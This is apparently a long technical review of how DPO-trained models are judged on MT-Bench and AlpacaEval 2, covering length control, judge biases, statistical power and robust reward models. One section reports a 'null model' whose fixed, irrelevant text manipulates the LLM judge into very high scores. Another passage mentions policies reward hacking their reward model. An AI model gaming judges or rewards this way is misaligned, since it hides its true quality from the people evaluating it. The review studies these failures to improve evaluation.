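MT-Bench scores can also rise a lot without much new knowledge. Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 conversations raised its score from 2.74 to 5.95, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a small dataset can quickly teach a style that GPT-4 prefers. Some of that gain was surely useful, since the original LLaMA had not been trained to answer questions. A DPO policy starts from a model that already has this training, so a change in style alone is less likely to help its users.

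### AlpacaEval 2 and the raw win rate

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 single-turn prompts, chosen to represent what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early chat model from Stanford. As Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe it, the baseline is a version of GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023, and the judge is also based on GPT-4 Turbo. The judge receives the prompt and the two answers in random order, and its output gives the probability $p_i$ that the policy's answer to prompt $i$ is better. The raw win rate is the average:

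$$\text{raw win rate} = \frac{100}{805}\sum_{i=1}^{805} p_i$$

A policy that matches GPT-4 Turbo in the judge's eyes scores 50%.

The raw win rate is very sensitive to length. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, it won 64.3% of the time against its ordinary answers. When they told it to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information, it won only 22.9%.

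### Controlling for length

The length-controlled win rate comes from a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preferences. For a policy's answer to prompt $x$, the predicted probability of a win is

$$\sigma\Big(\theta + \phi \tanh\big(\tfrac{\Delta L_x}{s}\big) + \psi\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's overall advantage over the baseline. $\Delta L_x$ is the length of the policy's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and $s$ is the standard deviation of this difference across prompts. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how much a longer answer helps, and the tanh function makes each further increase in length matter less. The last term accounts for the prompt's difficulty, where $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty estimated from all the models on the leaderboard and $\psi$ measures how strongly this policy's results depend on it.

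After fitting the regression to the judge's verdicts on one policy, Dubois and colleagues set the length difference to zero and average the predictions:

$$\text{length-controlled win rate} = \frac{100}{805}\sum_x \sigma\big(\theta + \psi\,\gamma_x\big)$$

In an invented example, DPO makes a policy's responses slightly worse but much longer. The table covers one prompt whose difficulty term is zero, with $\phi = 1$.

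| | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage over the baseline, θ | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Length difference, in standard deviations | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| Length term | −0.46 | +0.76 |
| Predicted win rate with actual lengths | 34% | 59% |
| Predicted win rate with equal lengths | 45% | 40% |

The raw rate rises by 25 points and the length-controlled rate falls by 5. Similar reversals occur between models on the real leaderboard. In March 2024, a DPO-trained Mistral model that returned the best of 16 samples had a raw win rate of 34.9%, against 23.6% for GPT-4, but its answers were almost twice as long. With length control, the Mistral model scored 30.0% and GPT-4 scored 38.1%.

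Length control also brought the leaderboard closer to human votes. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between the answers of two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. The evidence for that improvement is only suggestive (p = 0.07).

The correction is incomplete, however. The gap between concise and verbose prompting shrank from 41 points to 10 for GPT-4 Turbo, but only from 15 to 12 for Claude 2.1. Some of the remaining gap may be fair, since a very concise answer can omit useful information.

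The regression estimates $\phi$ from whether a policy does better on the prompts where its answers are relatively long. This is a weakness when nearly all of the policy's answers are much longer than the baseline's, because the tanh term is then close to 1 on every prompt and the regression can't separate a constant bonus for length from a real advantage. Dubois and colleagues also added a weak penalty on large values of $\phi$, which pushes such a bonus into $\theta$, where it counts as quality.

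The penalty in AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled regression makes the score harder to game. Without it, someone could cut most answers down to a few characters, and the regression would attribute the losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it.

Length control does not correct the judge's other biases, including its preference for lists and for its own answers. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding features for such biases to the regression. Length control also does not correct for confident errors that the judge misses.

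### How small a difference can each benchmark detect?

A win rate near 50% on 805 prompts has a standard error of $50/\sqrt{805}$, or about 1.8 points, if each prompt counts as a win or a loss. A 95% interval is about ±3.5 points. The error is somewhat smaller when the judge gives probabilities near one half, but the length-controlled rate also depends on estimated regression coefficients.

The interval for the difference between two policies is ±4.9 points if their results are independent. Two policies trained from the same model tend to win and lose on the same prompts, which narrows the interval to ±3.5 points if the correlation is 0.5. The largest gain over DPO that Rashidinejad and Tian report for POWER-DL is 13.0 points, which is far outside both intervals.

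These figures describe particular trained models, so a claim about a training method must also allow for variation between training runs. If win rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of a single score rises from 1.8 to 2.7 points.

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) reports the variances needed for a similar estimate on MT-Bench. Five models answered every question ten times, and the same five models judged all the answers. The table gives the variance from each source for three of the models.

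| Source of variance | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 1.530 | 0.882 | 0.634 |
| Repeated answers to one question | 0.266 | 0.238 | 0.076 |
| Residual | 1.486 | 1.130 | 0.564 |
| Choice of judge | 0.947 | 0.503 | 0.339 |

Of these models, Qwen 2.5 7B is the most similar to those used in most DPO experiments. With one judge and one answer per question, the first three rows give it a standard error of $\sqrt{3.28/80}$, or 0.20 points, and a 95% interval of ±0.40. For the difference between two such policies, the interval is ±0.56 if their results are independent and about ±0.41 if the same questions are hard for both. The second interval could be even narrower, since the residual may include quirks of the judge that affect both policies' scores in the same way.

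Zhu and colleagues report narrower margins for this model, from ±0.15 to ±0.27 depending on the judge, and label them 95% intervals. But their own variance estimates make these margins only one standard error, so the true 95% intervals are probably about twice as wide.

Comparisons between many models also show that MT-Bench separates models less well than AlpacaEval 2. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) took 20 leading models and counted the pairs whose 95% intervals did not overlap. MT-Bench separated 22.6% of the pairs and length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 separated 83.2%. *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) gives a lower figure for AlpacaEval 2, 73.3%. Yet the two benchmarks had almost the same rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, 0.90 and 0.92. MT-Bench therefore put the models in roughly the right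 order but could rarely separate those close in rank. Two DPO variants trained from the same model are likely to be closer in performance than most of these pairs.

### Agreement with people, and the judge's biases

Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of comparisons on MT-Bench questions, and the experts agreed with one another in 81%. With ties included, agreement on the first turn fell to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random choices. Agreement was nearly 100% for very unequal pairs of models but about 70% for closely matched pairs, which DPO studies usually compare.

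*STABLEVAL* (2026) reports much less human agreement on MT-Bench, with pairs of annotators agreeing 53% of the time and all annotators agreeing on only 16.6% of answers. Its 6,710 annotations are about twice the roughly 3,000 expert votes that Zheng and colleagues collected, which suggests that each vote was counted twice, once for the winning answer and once for the losing one. If so, some of the apparent disagreement arises because annotators compared the same answer with both stronger and weaker ones.

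Zheng and colleagues measured position bias by giving judges two similar answers to the same question and then swapping their order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases and favoured whichever answer came first in 30%. GPT-3.5 was consistent in 46% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. The test was hard because some of the answers were almost indistinguishable. Position bias has little effect on the average scores of either benchmark. MT-Bench grades one answer at a time, and AlpacaEval 2 randomises the order, so the bias mostly adds noise there.

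"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested for length bias by taking 23 answers that contained a numbered list and adding a reworded copy of each list, with no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, and GPT-4 only 9%. Although GPT-4 resists obvious repetition, GPT-4 Turbo still strongly favoured longer answers in the AlpacaEval experiments when the extra text wasn't a plain repeat.

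A judge's preference for related models is harder to measure, because its own answers may really be better. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when it judged itself than in human votes, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher, but they considered their data too limited to establish a bias. On AlpacaEval 2, Dubois and colleagues found that Mistral Large scored 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 45.5% when it judged itself. But Mistral Large also gave Claude 3 Opus a higher score than GPT-4 Turbo did (47.5% against 40.4%), and the five models compared kept the same ranking under all three judges.

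Zhu and colleagues' more recent results for MT-Bench are less reassuring. Each row of the table is a model that answered the questions, and each column is a judge.

| Model | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 |
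| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each gave their own answers the highest score. Qwen scored its own answers as tied for first, although they came last on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated Gemini's answers above its own.

The measured size of an improvement also depends on the judge. Llama 3.3 70B leads Qwen 2.5 7B by 1.42 points when Gemini is the judge and by 0.32 when Llama is, but trails slightly when Qwen is. A half-point gain on MT-Bench is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which judge was used.

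Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges so that each scores an equal share of the answers. This cancels the judges' average differences in strictness at no extra cost, whereas adding more questions would not remove them. In their simulations, a single randomly chosen judge ranked a different model first than the full panel did 51% of the time, compared with 20% under rotation. Rotation cannot remove a bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for long answers.

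### A constant answer that wins

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), a "null model" that returned the same text to every prompt achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and a score of 9.55 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 had scored 8.99 in 2023. The text was irrelevant to the prompts and worked by manipulating the judge. Length control did not prevent this because it adjusts the judge's verdicts only for length.

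Anyone who read the null model's answers would notice the trick at once, but the paper warns that a cheat could use a language model to write less conspicuous ones, and it calls for countermeasures. Rotating judges might help against text written to fool one particular model, but Zhu and colleagues designed their method to cancel differences in strictness, not to detect cheating. A more direct safeguard would be to check separately that each answer addresses its prompt, which neither benchmark's original scoring procedure does.

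The result shows that a model can get a high score from an LLM judge without answering the question, but it doesn't imply that ordinary DPO policies do this.

### The benchmarks in 2026

Researchers still report AlpacaEval 2 scores in 2026, and even small models now beat its baseline. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Instruct against a Skywork reward model to compare GRPO with their own reinforcement learning method, DPPO.

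| Model | Length-controlled | Raw | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 59.39% | 69.38% | 3,147 |
| After GRPO | 77.05% | 72.20% | 1,756 |
| After DPPO | 80.90% | 79.93% | 2,003 |

GRPO's raw win rate rose by less than 3 points, which could be sampling error, while its length-controlled win rate rose by almost 18. Training had shortened the average answer by 44%, and the judge rated the shorter answers about as highly as the old ones. The length-control regression therefore estimates a large improvement in quality at equal length.

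Qi and colleagues describe 80.90% as a new record on the benchmark's community leaderboard, though it is below the null model's 86.5%. They report the model from training step 150 because later versions scored lower on AlpacaEval 2, even as their reward kept rising. They attribute the decline to reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in the reward model. Choosing a version by its benchmark score also tends to inflate the reported score.

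At this level, further progress is harder to see. Another improvement as large as the one from 59.4% to 80.9%, measured in log-odds, would raise the win rate only to about 92%, a gain of 12 points instead of 21. The original judge, a model from 2023, may also miss errors in stronger models' answers.

Some researchers change the judge or the baseline, which makes their scores not comparable with the leaderboard. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek-V3 as the judge on both benchmarks. Their baseline for AlpacaEval 2 was their own fine-tuned version of Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model. Their best policy's length-controlled win rate of 70.8% is therefore against this small model, not GPT-4 Turbo. On MT-Bench, the policy scored 5.06 and the starting model 4.56, a gain close to the smallest that 80 questions can detect.

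MT-Bench can no longer reliably separate strong models. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each averaged between 8.6 and 8.8 across the five judges, and all three scored above 9.6 when Gemini was the judge. Smaller models still have room to improve, since Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 7.1. For DPO experiments on models of that size, sampling error and the choice of judge are therefore bigger problems than the scale's upper limit.

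## What a robust reward model changes in the DPO policy

A direct way to test a robust reward model is to use it to select the pairs for DPO, keep everything else the same, and compare the resulting policy with one trained on pairs selected using an ordinary reward model. Liu and colleagues ran this comparison for RRM in 2024, focusing on artifacts such as length. An equivalent experiment for flipped labels is much harder to find.

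### Four reward models and one starting model

The DPO policy and the reward models all started from Gemma-2-9b-it, a 9-billion-parameter chat model from Google. This model generated five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and the reward model compared all ten pairs to find the best and worst answers. DPO then trained the policy on these best-worst pairs for at most two passes.

Liu and colleagues did this with an ordinary reward model, ODIN, RRM, and a version of RRM trained on data without ties. The table gives the scores of the four DPO policies. Win rates are percentages and length is the average number of characters per answer on AlpacaEval 2.

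| Reward model | MT-Bench, turn 1 | MT-Bench, turn 2 | MT-Bench, overall | Length-controlled | Raw | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.02 | 6.33 | 7.27 | 33.46 | 41.07 | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 8.66 | 8.13 | 8.39 | 48.29 | 37.13 | 1,559 |
| RRM | 8.70 | 7.87 | 8.31 | 52.49 | 43.31 | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties | 8.65 | 8.21 | 8.44 | 51.73 | 43.24 | 1,722 |

Replacing the ordinary reward model with RRM raised the length-controlled win rate by 19 points but the raw win rate by only 2.2 points, which is within sampling error. The judge therefore rated the two policies' answers about equally before any adjustment for length. But the RRM policy's answers were 29% shorter, and the length-controlled rate is higher for a policy that does as well with less text. In log-odds, the scale the length regression uses, the raw rate rose by 0.09 and the controlled rate by 0.79, so almost nine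 tenths of the controlled gain comes from the length adjustment.

The adjustment may still reflect a real improvement. A user who gets an equally good answer in fewer words is better off, and brevity alone does not normally raise the length-controlled win rate. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, it still scored lower than the verbose version after length control. However, Liu and colleagues describe length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 as equivalent to their approach when length is the only artifact, so this benchmark is especially favourable to reward models that ignore length.

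MT-Bench is a useful second test because it doesn't adjust for length and, if anything, favours long answers. Yet the ordinary policy scored one point lower than the RRM policy, which is more than the half a point or so that sampling error could explain.

Much of the MT-Bench gain comes from the second turn, where RRM led by 1.54 points, compared with 0.68 on the first. The ordinary policy's score fell by 1.69 points between turns, while the other three fell by 0.44 to 0.83. Second-turn questions often ask for a rewrite under some constraint. A policy that has learned to write at length may handle these badly, but Liu and colleagues do not investigate the cause. The ordinary policy's overall score, 7.27, is higher than the average of its two turns, 7.18, possibly because some second-turn grades are missing. If so, the true gain is slightly larger than reported.

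### Improvement or avoided damage?

The comparison does not include Gemma-2-9b-it before DPO, so the 19-point difference between the two policies is hard to interpret. RRM may have made the policy much better than the starting model. Or the ordinary reward model may have made it worse by filling the training pairs with long chosen answers, and RRM may only have avoided that damage. For a developer deciding whether to run DPO at all, the difference from the starting model matters more than the difference between the two policies.

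Most of RRM's gain does not depend on its additional training examples or on any defence against artifacts other than length. Liu and colleagues trained ODIN, which targets only length, on the same 700,000 pairs as the ordinary reward model, whereas RRM had 2.4 million examples. ODIN's policy still matched RRM's on MT-Bench and gained 14.8 points on the length-controlled rate, compared with RRM's 19.

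RRM leads ODIN on AlpacaEval 2 by 4.2 points in length-controlled win rate and 6.2 points in raw win rate. The length-controlled lead is close to the smallest difference that 805 prompts can detect, while the raw lead is harder to attribute to chance. But RRM's answers were 11% longer, so part of the raw lead may come from the judge's usual preference for length. ODIN's policy also had a lower raw win rate than the ordinary policy, so ODIN may have made answers shorter than the judge prefers.

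Leaving out the ties, which tests part of RRM's theory, lowered the controlled win rate by only 0.8 points and raised the overall MT-Bench score by 0.13. Liu and colleagues conclude that the omission slightly hurts quality, but neither difference is distinguishable from noise, so the experiment provides no evidence that the ties matter to the policy.

### The best-of-*n* results

Best-of-*n* tests a reward model without policy training. Liu and colleagues sampled 8 or 64 answers to each AlpacaEval 2 prompt from Gemma-2-9b-it and submitted the one the reward model ranked highest. They also trained smaller reward models from Gemma-2-2b-it and used them to rank answers from the same 9-billion-parameter model. In the table, each result for 8 answers is followed by the result for 64. The second column is the reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench.

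| Reward model | RewardBench | Length-controlled | Raw | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2B | 71.01 | 44.21 → 47.32 | 45.83 → 52.23 | 2,264 → 2,316 |
| RRM, 2B | 72.25 | 54.37 → 60.42 | 47.19 → 56.50 | 1,749 → 1,870 |
| Ordinary, 9B | 80.61 | 36.87 → 40.52 | 50.14 → 57.62 | 3,072 → 2,992 |
| RRM, 9B | 84.15 | 47.68 → 62.82 | 53.19 → 63.03 | 1,770 → 1,770 |

When choosing among 64 answers, the larger RRM had a raw win rate 5.4 points above the ordinary model's, and the smaller RRM's was 4.3 points above. These are the strongest signs in the paper that RRM picks answers the judge prefers even without an adjustment for length. RRM also gained more from having more answers to choose from. Going from 8 answers to 64 raised the length-controlled win rate by 15.1 points with the larger RRM, but by only 3.7 with the larger ordinary model. This may be because the ordinary model increasingly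 gives its top scores to answers that exploit its biases.

The lengths reported for the larger RRM's picks may be unreliable. In the ten other sets of answers that Liu and colleagues report, including those from the DPO policies, length control lowered the win rate of every set that averaged over 2,200 characters and raised that of every set under 1,900. The larger RRM's picks averaged 1,770 characters with both 8 and 64 candidates, yet length control lowered their win rates by 5.5 and 0.2 points respectively. The length-control regression works prompt by prompt, so average length does not determine its result. Still, the pattern is hard to explain and the two averages are identical, so one of the reported figures may be wrong. The raw win rates do not depend on the recorded lengths.

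The answers picked by the smaller RRM were on average 121 characters longer when it chose from 64 answers instead of 8. With a reward model that was neutral about length, the average would stay roughly the same unless longer answers were better. This RRM may therefore retain a mild preference for length, which the gap in Liu and colleagues' proof would allow.

DPO transferred only part of the reward model's benefit to the policy. The RRM policy's raw win rate was 43.3%, ten points below the rate for picking the best of eight answers from the starting model. The ordinary policy was nine points below its own best-of-eight result. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least comparable to best-of-128 sampling in dialogue, but they used much weaker models. The DPO runs here may have been too short, or their settings too conservative, to use all the information in the pairs.

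### Runs that would separate the causes

Five additional runs would show how much of the improvement is due to RRM's treatment of artifacts.

| Additional run | What it would isolate |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b-it scored without DPO | Whether RRM improved the policy or the ordinary model damaged it |
| RRM trained on 700,000 examples drawn at random from its 2.4 million | The effect of the amount of training |
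| Ordinary reward model, with only pairs of similar length kept for DPO | Whether a length filter does as well as RRM |
| RRM's pairs, resampled to have the same length gaps as the ordinary model's | What RRM contributes apart from length |
| Each policy trained several times | Variation between training runs |

The amount of training is hard to control for. An ordinary reward model could train on its 700,000 pairs three or four times to match RRM's 2.4 million examples, but Liu and colleagues found one pass best, so the repetition might make it worse. Training RRM on a random sample of 700,000 of its examples avoids this problem. The sample would contain only about 200,000 of the original pairs, so if RRM still beat the ordinary model, the amount of training could not be the reason.

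RRM's training set also differs in difficulty, because Liu and colleagues filtered out the easy added examples. Training on examples that a model gets wrong can help regardless of their content, so one version of the smaller training set should include unfiltered additions.

The length filter is the easiest way to reduce the bias, and the developers of Olmo 3 already used one. If the ordinary reward model with such a filter came close to 52%, developers would have little reason to retrain it for length alone. RRM would then be worth using only if it resisted artifacts that developers have not thought to measure. The tests with a planted phrase and emoji suggest that it can, but Liu and colleagues ran them only with best-of-*n* and did not train DPO policies on the altered data.

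### Experiments with flipped labels

A comparable experiment for label noise would flip a known share of the human labels and train an ordinary and a robust reward model on the noisy labels. Each model would then choose pairs from the same sampled answers, and DPO would train one policy on each set of pairs. Very few studies, if any, complete all these steps. Researchers who flip labels usually either make the DPO loss itself robust or use the robust reward model for something other than DPO.

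*R3* (2025) uses the downstream half of this design, comparing reward models through DPO policies trained from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on single-turn English prompts from HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset of human preferences. GPT-4.1-mini judges the policies on MT-Bench and WildBench. *R3* uses WildBench rather than AlpacaEval 2 because WildBench's prompts are harder and more realistic. It uses DPO partly because some of the rival reward models only compare pairs of answers, so they could not supply the single-answer scores that reinforcement learning needs. However, robustness in *R3* means robustness to changes in the rubric, the written criteria for judging an answer, and not to wrong labels.

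*TLRS-DPO* (2026) flips preference labels and reports AlpacaEval 2 results, but it has no robust reward model. Its loss penalises only the tokens it classifies as high-risk, which is meant to limit how much the policy can learn from a corrupted pair. With 20% of labels flipped, its win rate fell less than those of the compared methods. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) also builds the protection into DPO, with a method called DPO-PRO. It treats the preferences of Eurus, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, as true and flips them with probability 0.3 or 0.6 during training. DPO-PRO's advantage grew with the noise, but at 0.6 most labels are wrong, so a method can do well simply by learning less from them. According to the paper, the reward scores used for evaluation are also only a proxy for quality, especially for unfamiliar answers.

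Zhang and colleagues tested the DPO version of their collaborative method, in which two policies select each other's pairs. They trained Llama-3.2-3B policies on flipped labels and had GPT-4 compare each policy's answers with the reference answers used for fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won, first for DPO and then for the collaborative version.

| Labels flipped | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue | Reddit summaries |
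|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 → 84 | 65 → 73 | 51 → 52 |
| 20% | 77 → 82 | 63 → 73 | 40 → 48 |
| 40% | 70 → 80 | 61 → 71 | 29 → 43 |

On helpful dialogue and summaries, the collaborative version's advantage grew as more labels were flipped, which is expected of a method that finds flipped labels. On harmless dialogue, the advantage was 8 to 10 points however many labels were flipped, so most of it probably doesn't come from finding them.

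Zhang and colleagues also compared the two policies directly on MT-Bench questions. Without added flips, the collaborative policy won 45% of comparisons and lost 26%. With 40% of labels flipped, it won 61% and lost 9%. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts taken from Chatbot Arena, its wins rose from 34% to 51% and its losses fell from 28% to 14%. These win rates are relative to DPO trained on the same faulty labels, so they rise partly because DPO gets worse. The experiment does not show whether an explicit reward model would have chosen better or worse pairs.

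For explicit reward models, the evidence comes from other uses of their scores. Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on clean labels and another with 30% of labels flipped, then used each for PPO. They measured true quality with a separate reward model. The policy trained with the clean reward model kept improving, while the other policy's true score declined late in training as it moved further from the reference model. Their win rates on helpful dialogue were 74.3% and 48.7%, respectively. Flipped labels in the reward model's training data can thus seriously harm a policy. But the experiment did not test a robust reward model, and the late decline occurred under PPO, where the policy can continue to find and exploit errors in the reward. DPO on a fixed set of pairs gives it less opportunity to do so.

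Wang and colleagues' best-of-20 test of URM is the closest substitute for the missing experiment, because the answer URM ranks first among 20 samples would be the chosen answer in a best-worst pair. URM picked better answers under label noise, which suggests that it would also give DPO better chosen answers, but the test does not cover the rejected ones. Pan and colleagues' policy results for SelectiveRM come from GRPO, and POWER-DL uses an ordinary reward model for its on-policy pairs, so neither shows how a robust reward model changes a DPO policy.

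### Does a more accurate reward model give a better policy?

Training a policy for every candidate reward model takes a lot of compute, and many studies measure only the reward model's accuracy. Oprea and Bâra, for instance, evaluate their bias-aware reward model by how well it ranks pairs from HH-RLHF. Measuring accuracy is enough only if it predicts the quality of the resulting policy.

In Liu and colleagues' four best-of-*n* experiments, the reward models rank in the same order by raw win rate as by RewardBench accuracy, with both 8 and 64 candidates. Length-controlled win rates do not follow accuracy. With 64 candidates, the smaller RRM led the larger ordinary model by 20 points, although its accuracy was 8 points lower. The most accurate ordinary model even did worse than the small ordinary one. The length-controlled rate depended on whether the reward model had been trained to ignore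 artifacts, which average RewardBench accuracy hardly reflects.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) examined the question with many more reward models. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts, mostly unpublished requests from real users. For most prompts, a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

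To measure how well RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-*n* results, the researchers generated 16 answers to each question in seven other benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2 and tests of maths and coding. They then had 113 reward models choose among the answers. The correlation between a reward model's score and the average quality of its choices was 0.87. The subset on factual accuracy was the best predictor. *RM-Bench* (2024) similarly found that reward models that were more accurate on its pairs gave better best-of-*n* results in coding and maths.

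The 0.87 depends partly on the model that wrote the answers. Malik and colleagues used Tulu 3 8B SFT, whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. When they tried stronger chat models, so many of the 16 answers were correct that the choice among them mattered little. Developers often run DPO on models that are already well trained, as Liu and colleagues did with Gemma-2-9b-it. The sampled answers from such models differ less, and accuracy on a general benchmark may be less informative.

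A reward model's accuracy was much less predictive once the model was used to train a policy. Malik and colleagues ran PPO on Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models and averaged each resulting policy's scores on nine tasks. The starting model scored 54.1. The columns below give ranges, and the best-of-16 averages cover a different set of tasks than the PPO scores.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
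|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu base, similar prompts, flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu base, different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

Among the nine reward models that shared the policy's lineage and prompts, accuracy ranged from 50% to 69%, while the PPO result varied by only 1.2 points. Calculated from the reported scores, accuracy has a correlation of about −0.3 with the PPO result and about 0.7 with the best-of-16 result. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from several PPO configurations for each reward model, which probably narrows the differences in the PPO results. Even so, higher accuracy had no visible effect on the policy.

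Malik and colleagues deliberately trained three reward models on flipped labels. One scored 21.9, slightly below guessing, and left the policy performing almost exactly as it did at the start. Another scored 6.1 and made the policy far worse. Together with Zhang and colleagues' PPO result, this suggests that faulty labels are very damaging when they push a reward model's accuracy below some threshold, but that further accuracy above it brings little. If the same holds for DPO, a robust reward model would be most valuable when an ordinary one would fall below that threshold.

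In Malik and colleagues' results, PPO with an explicit reward model scored only slightly higher than DPO. The best PPO policy scored 60.7, while Tulu 3 8B DPO, trained directly on the same preference data as their reward models, scored 60.3.

For some reward models, label accuracy is a misleading measure. *R-Align* (2026) studies generative reward models, which write out their reasons before giving a verdict. On pairs from HelpSteer3, the models' accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37 with the quality of the policies they trained. A score that also takes account of whether the reasoning is sound had a correlation of 0.95. The accuracies were all between 73% and 76%, and a correlation over such a narrow range is bound to be weak. But the result is consistent with reward models relying on artifacts such as length. A model that scores the right answer higher because it is longer counts as accurate,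 but fails when the policy starts to produce long answers that are wrong.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls this discrepancy between benchmark accuracy and policy quality the "proxy gap". It tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, and reports that its scores correlate better than other benchmarks' scores with both best-of-*n* and PPO results. A benchmark close to the intended use may therefore predict policy quality better than a general one.

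### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a mathematical reason why accuracy is not enough. Accuracy records only whether the reward model puts two answers in the right order. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO also depend on how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues measure this by the reward variance, the variance of the scores over answers that the policy itself would give:

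$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big(r(x,y)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi_\theta}\Big(\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big)$$

If the variance is low, the objective is nearly flat around the current policy, and the gradient gives it little direction. Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

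$$\Big(\text{average reward variance of the starting policy}\Big)^{-1/3}$$

This bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's own scores.

Suppose a policy gives three answers about eggs equally often. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, in the right order. Another scores the worst answer −0.5, the middle one 0.5 and the best one 0.4, so it ranks the top two in the wrong order. The variance of the accurate model's scores is about 3,000 times smaller, and the minimum time needed to train the policy with it is about 14 times as long. Training with the inaccurate model may soon move the policy away from the worst answer, while training with the accurate one has hardly begun to change it.

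A developer could multiply the accurate model's scores by 100, and Razin and colleagues normalise rewards in their experiments to remove such differences in scale. Normalisation does not help if the reward model's scores differ mainly among answers that the policy never gives. For example, if a reward model gave every off-topic answer a very low score and all on-topic answers nearly the same score, its scores would have a wide range overall but almost no variance for a policy that always stays on topic. RRM's additional training pairs all include at least one off-topic answer, so this problem is worth checking for when developers use methods like RRM for reinforcement learning.

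Razin and colleagues also prove that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model trains it arbitrarily slowly, while some almost entirely inaccurate one trains it much faster. The inaccurate model's accuracy can be as low as $2/N$, where $N$ is the number of possible answers. A model has this accuracy if it correctly ranks one answer above all the others and gets every other pair wrong, and that one answer may be all the policy needs to learn. The proof uses a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each answer, but in experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, a reward model with higher variance sometimes led to better policies than the true reward did.

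These results do not carry over directly to DPO. When DPO trains on best-worst pairs, a score gap of 0.01 produces the same label as a gap of 1, so low reward variance does not flatten the loss. It does make the labels less reliable, because a small scoring error can reverse the order of two answers with nearly equal scores. Low variance affects reward distillation more, because distillation trains the policy to reproduce the size of each gap. If all the gaps are small, the distilled policy stays close to the reference model.

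### The match between reward model and policy

A reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another, so Razin and colleagues conclude that no single reward model is best for every policy. A benchmark that tests reward models in isolation cannot detect this. It usually measures accuracy on answers from other models, which may differ greatly from the policy's own.

In Malik and colleagues' PPO experiments, the three reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were the most accurate of the 17 and made the best choices in best-of-16, but they improved the Tulu policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. Weaker reward models from the policy's own lineage improved it by more than 5 points. Reducing the KL penalty did not close the gap. Training a Tulu-based reward model on prompts unlike those in PPO also hurt results, but less. Other reward-model benchmarks, including the original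 RewardBench and RM-Bench, also did not predict these results.

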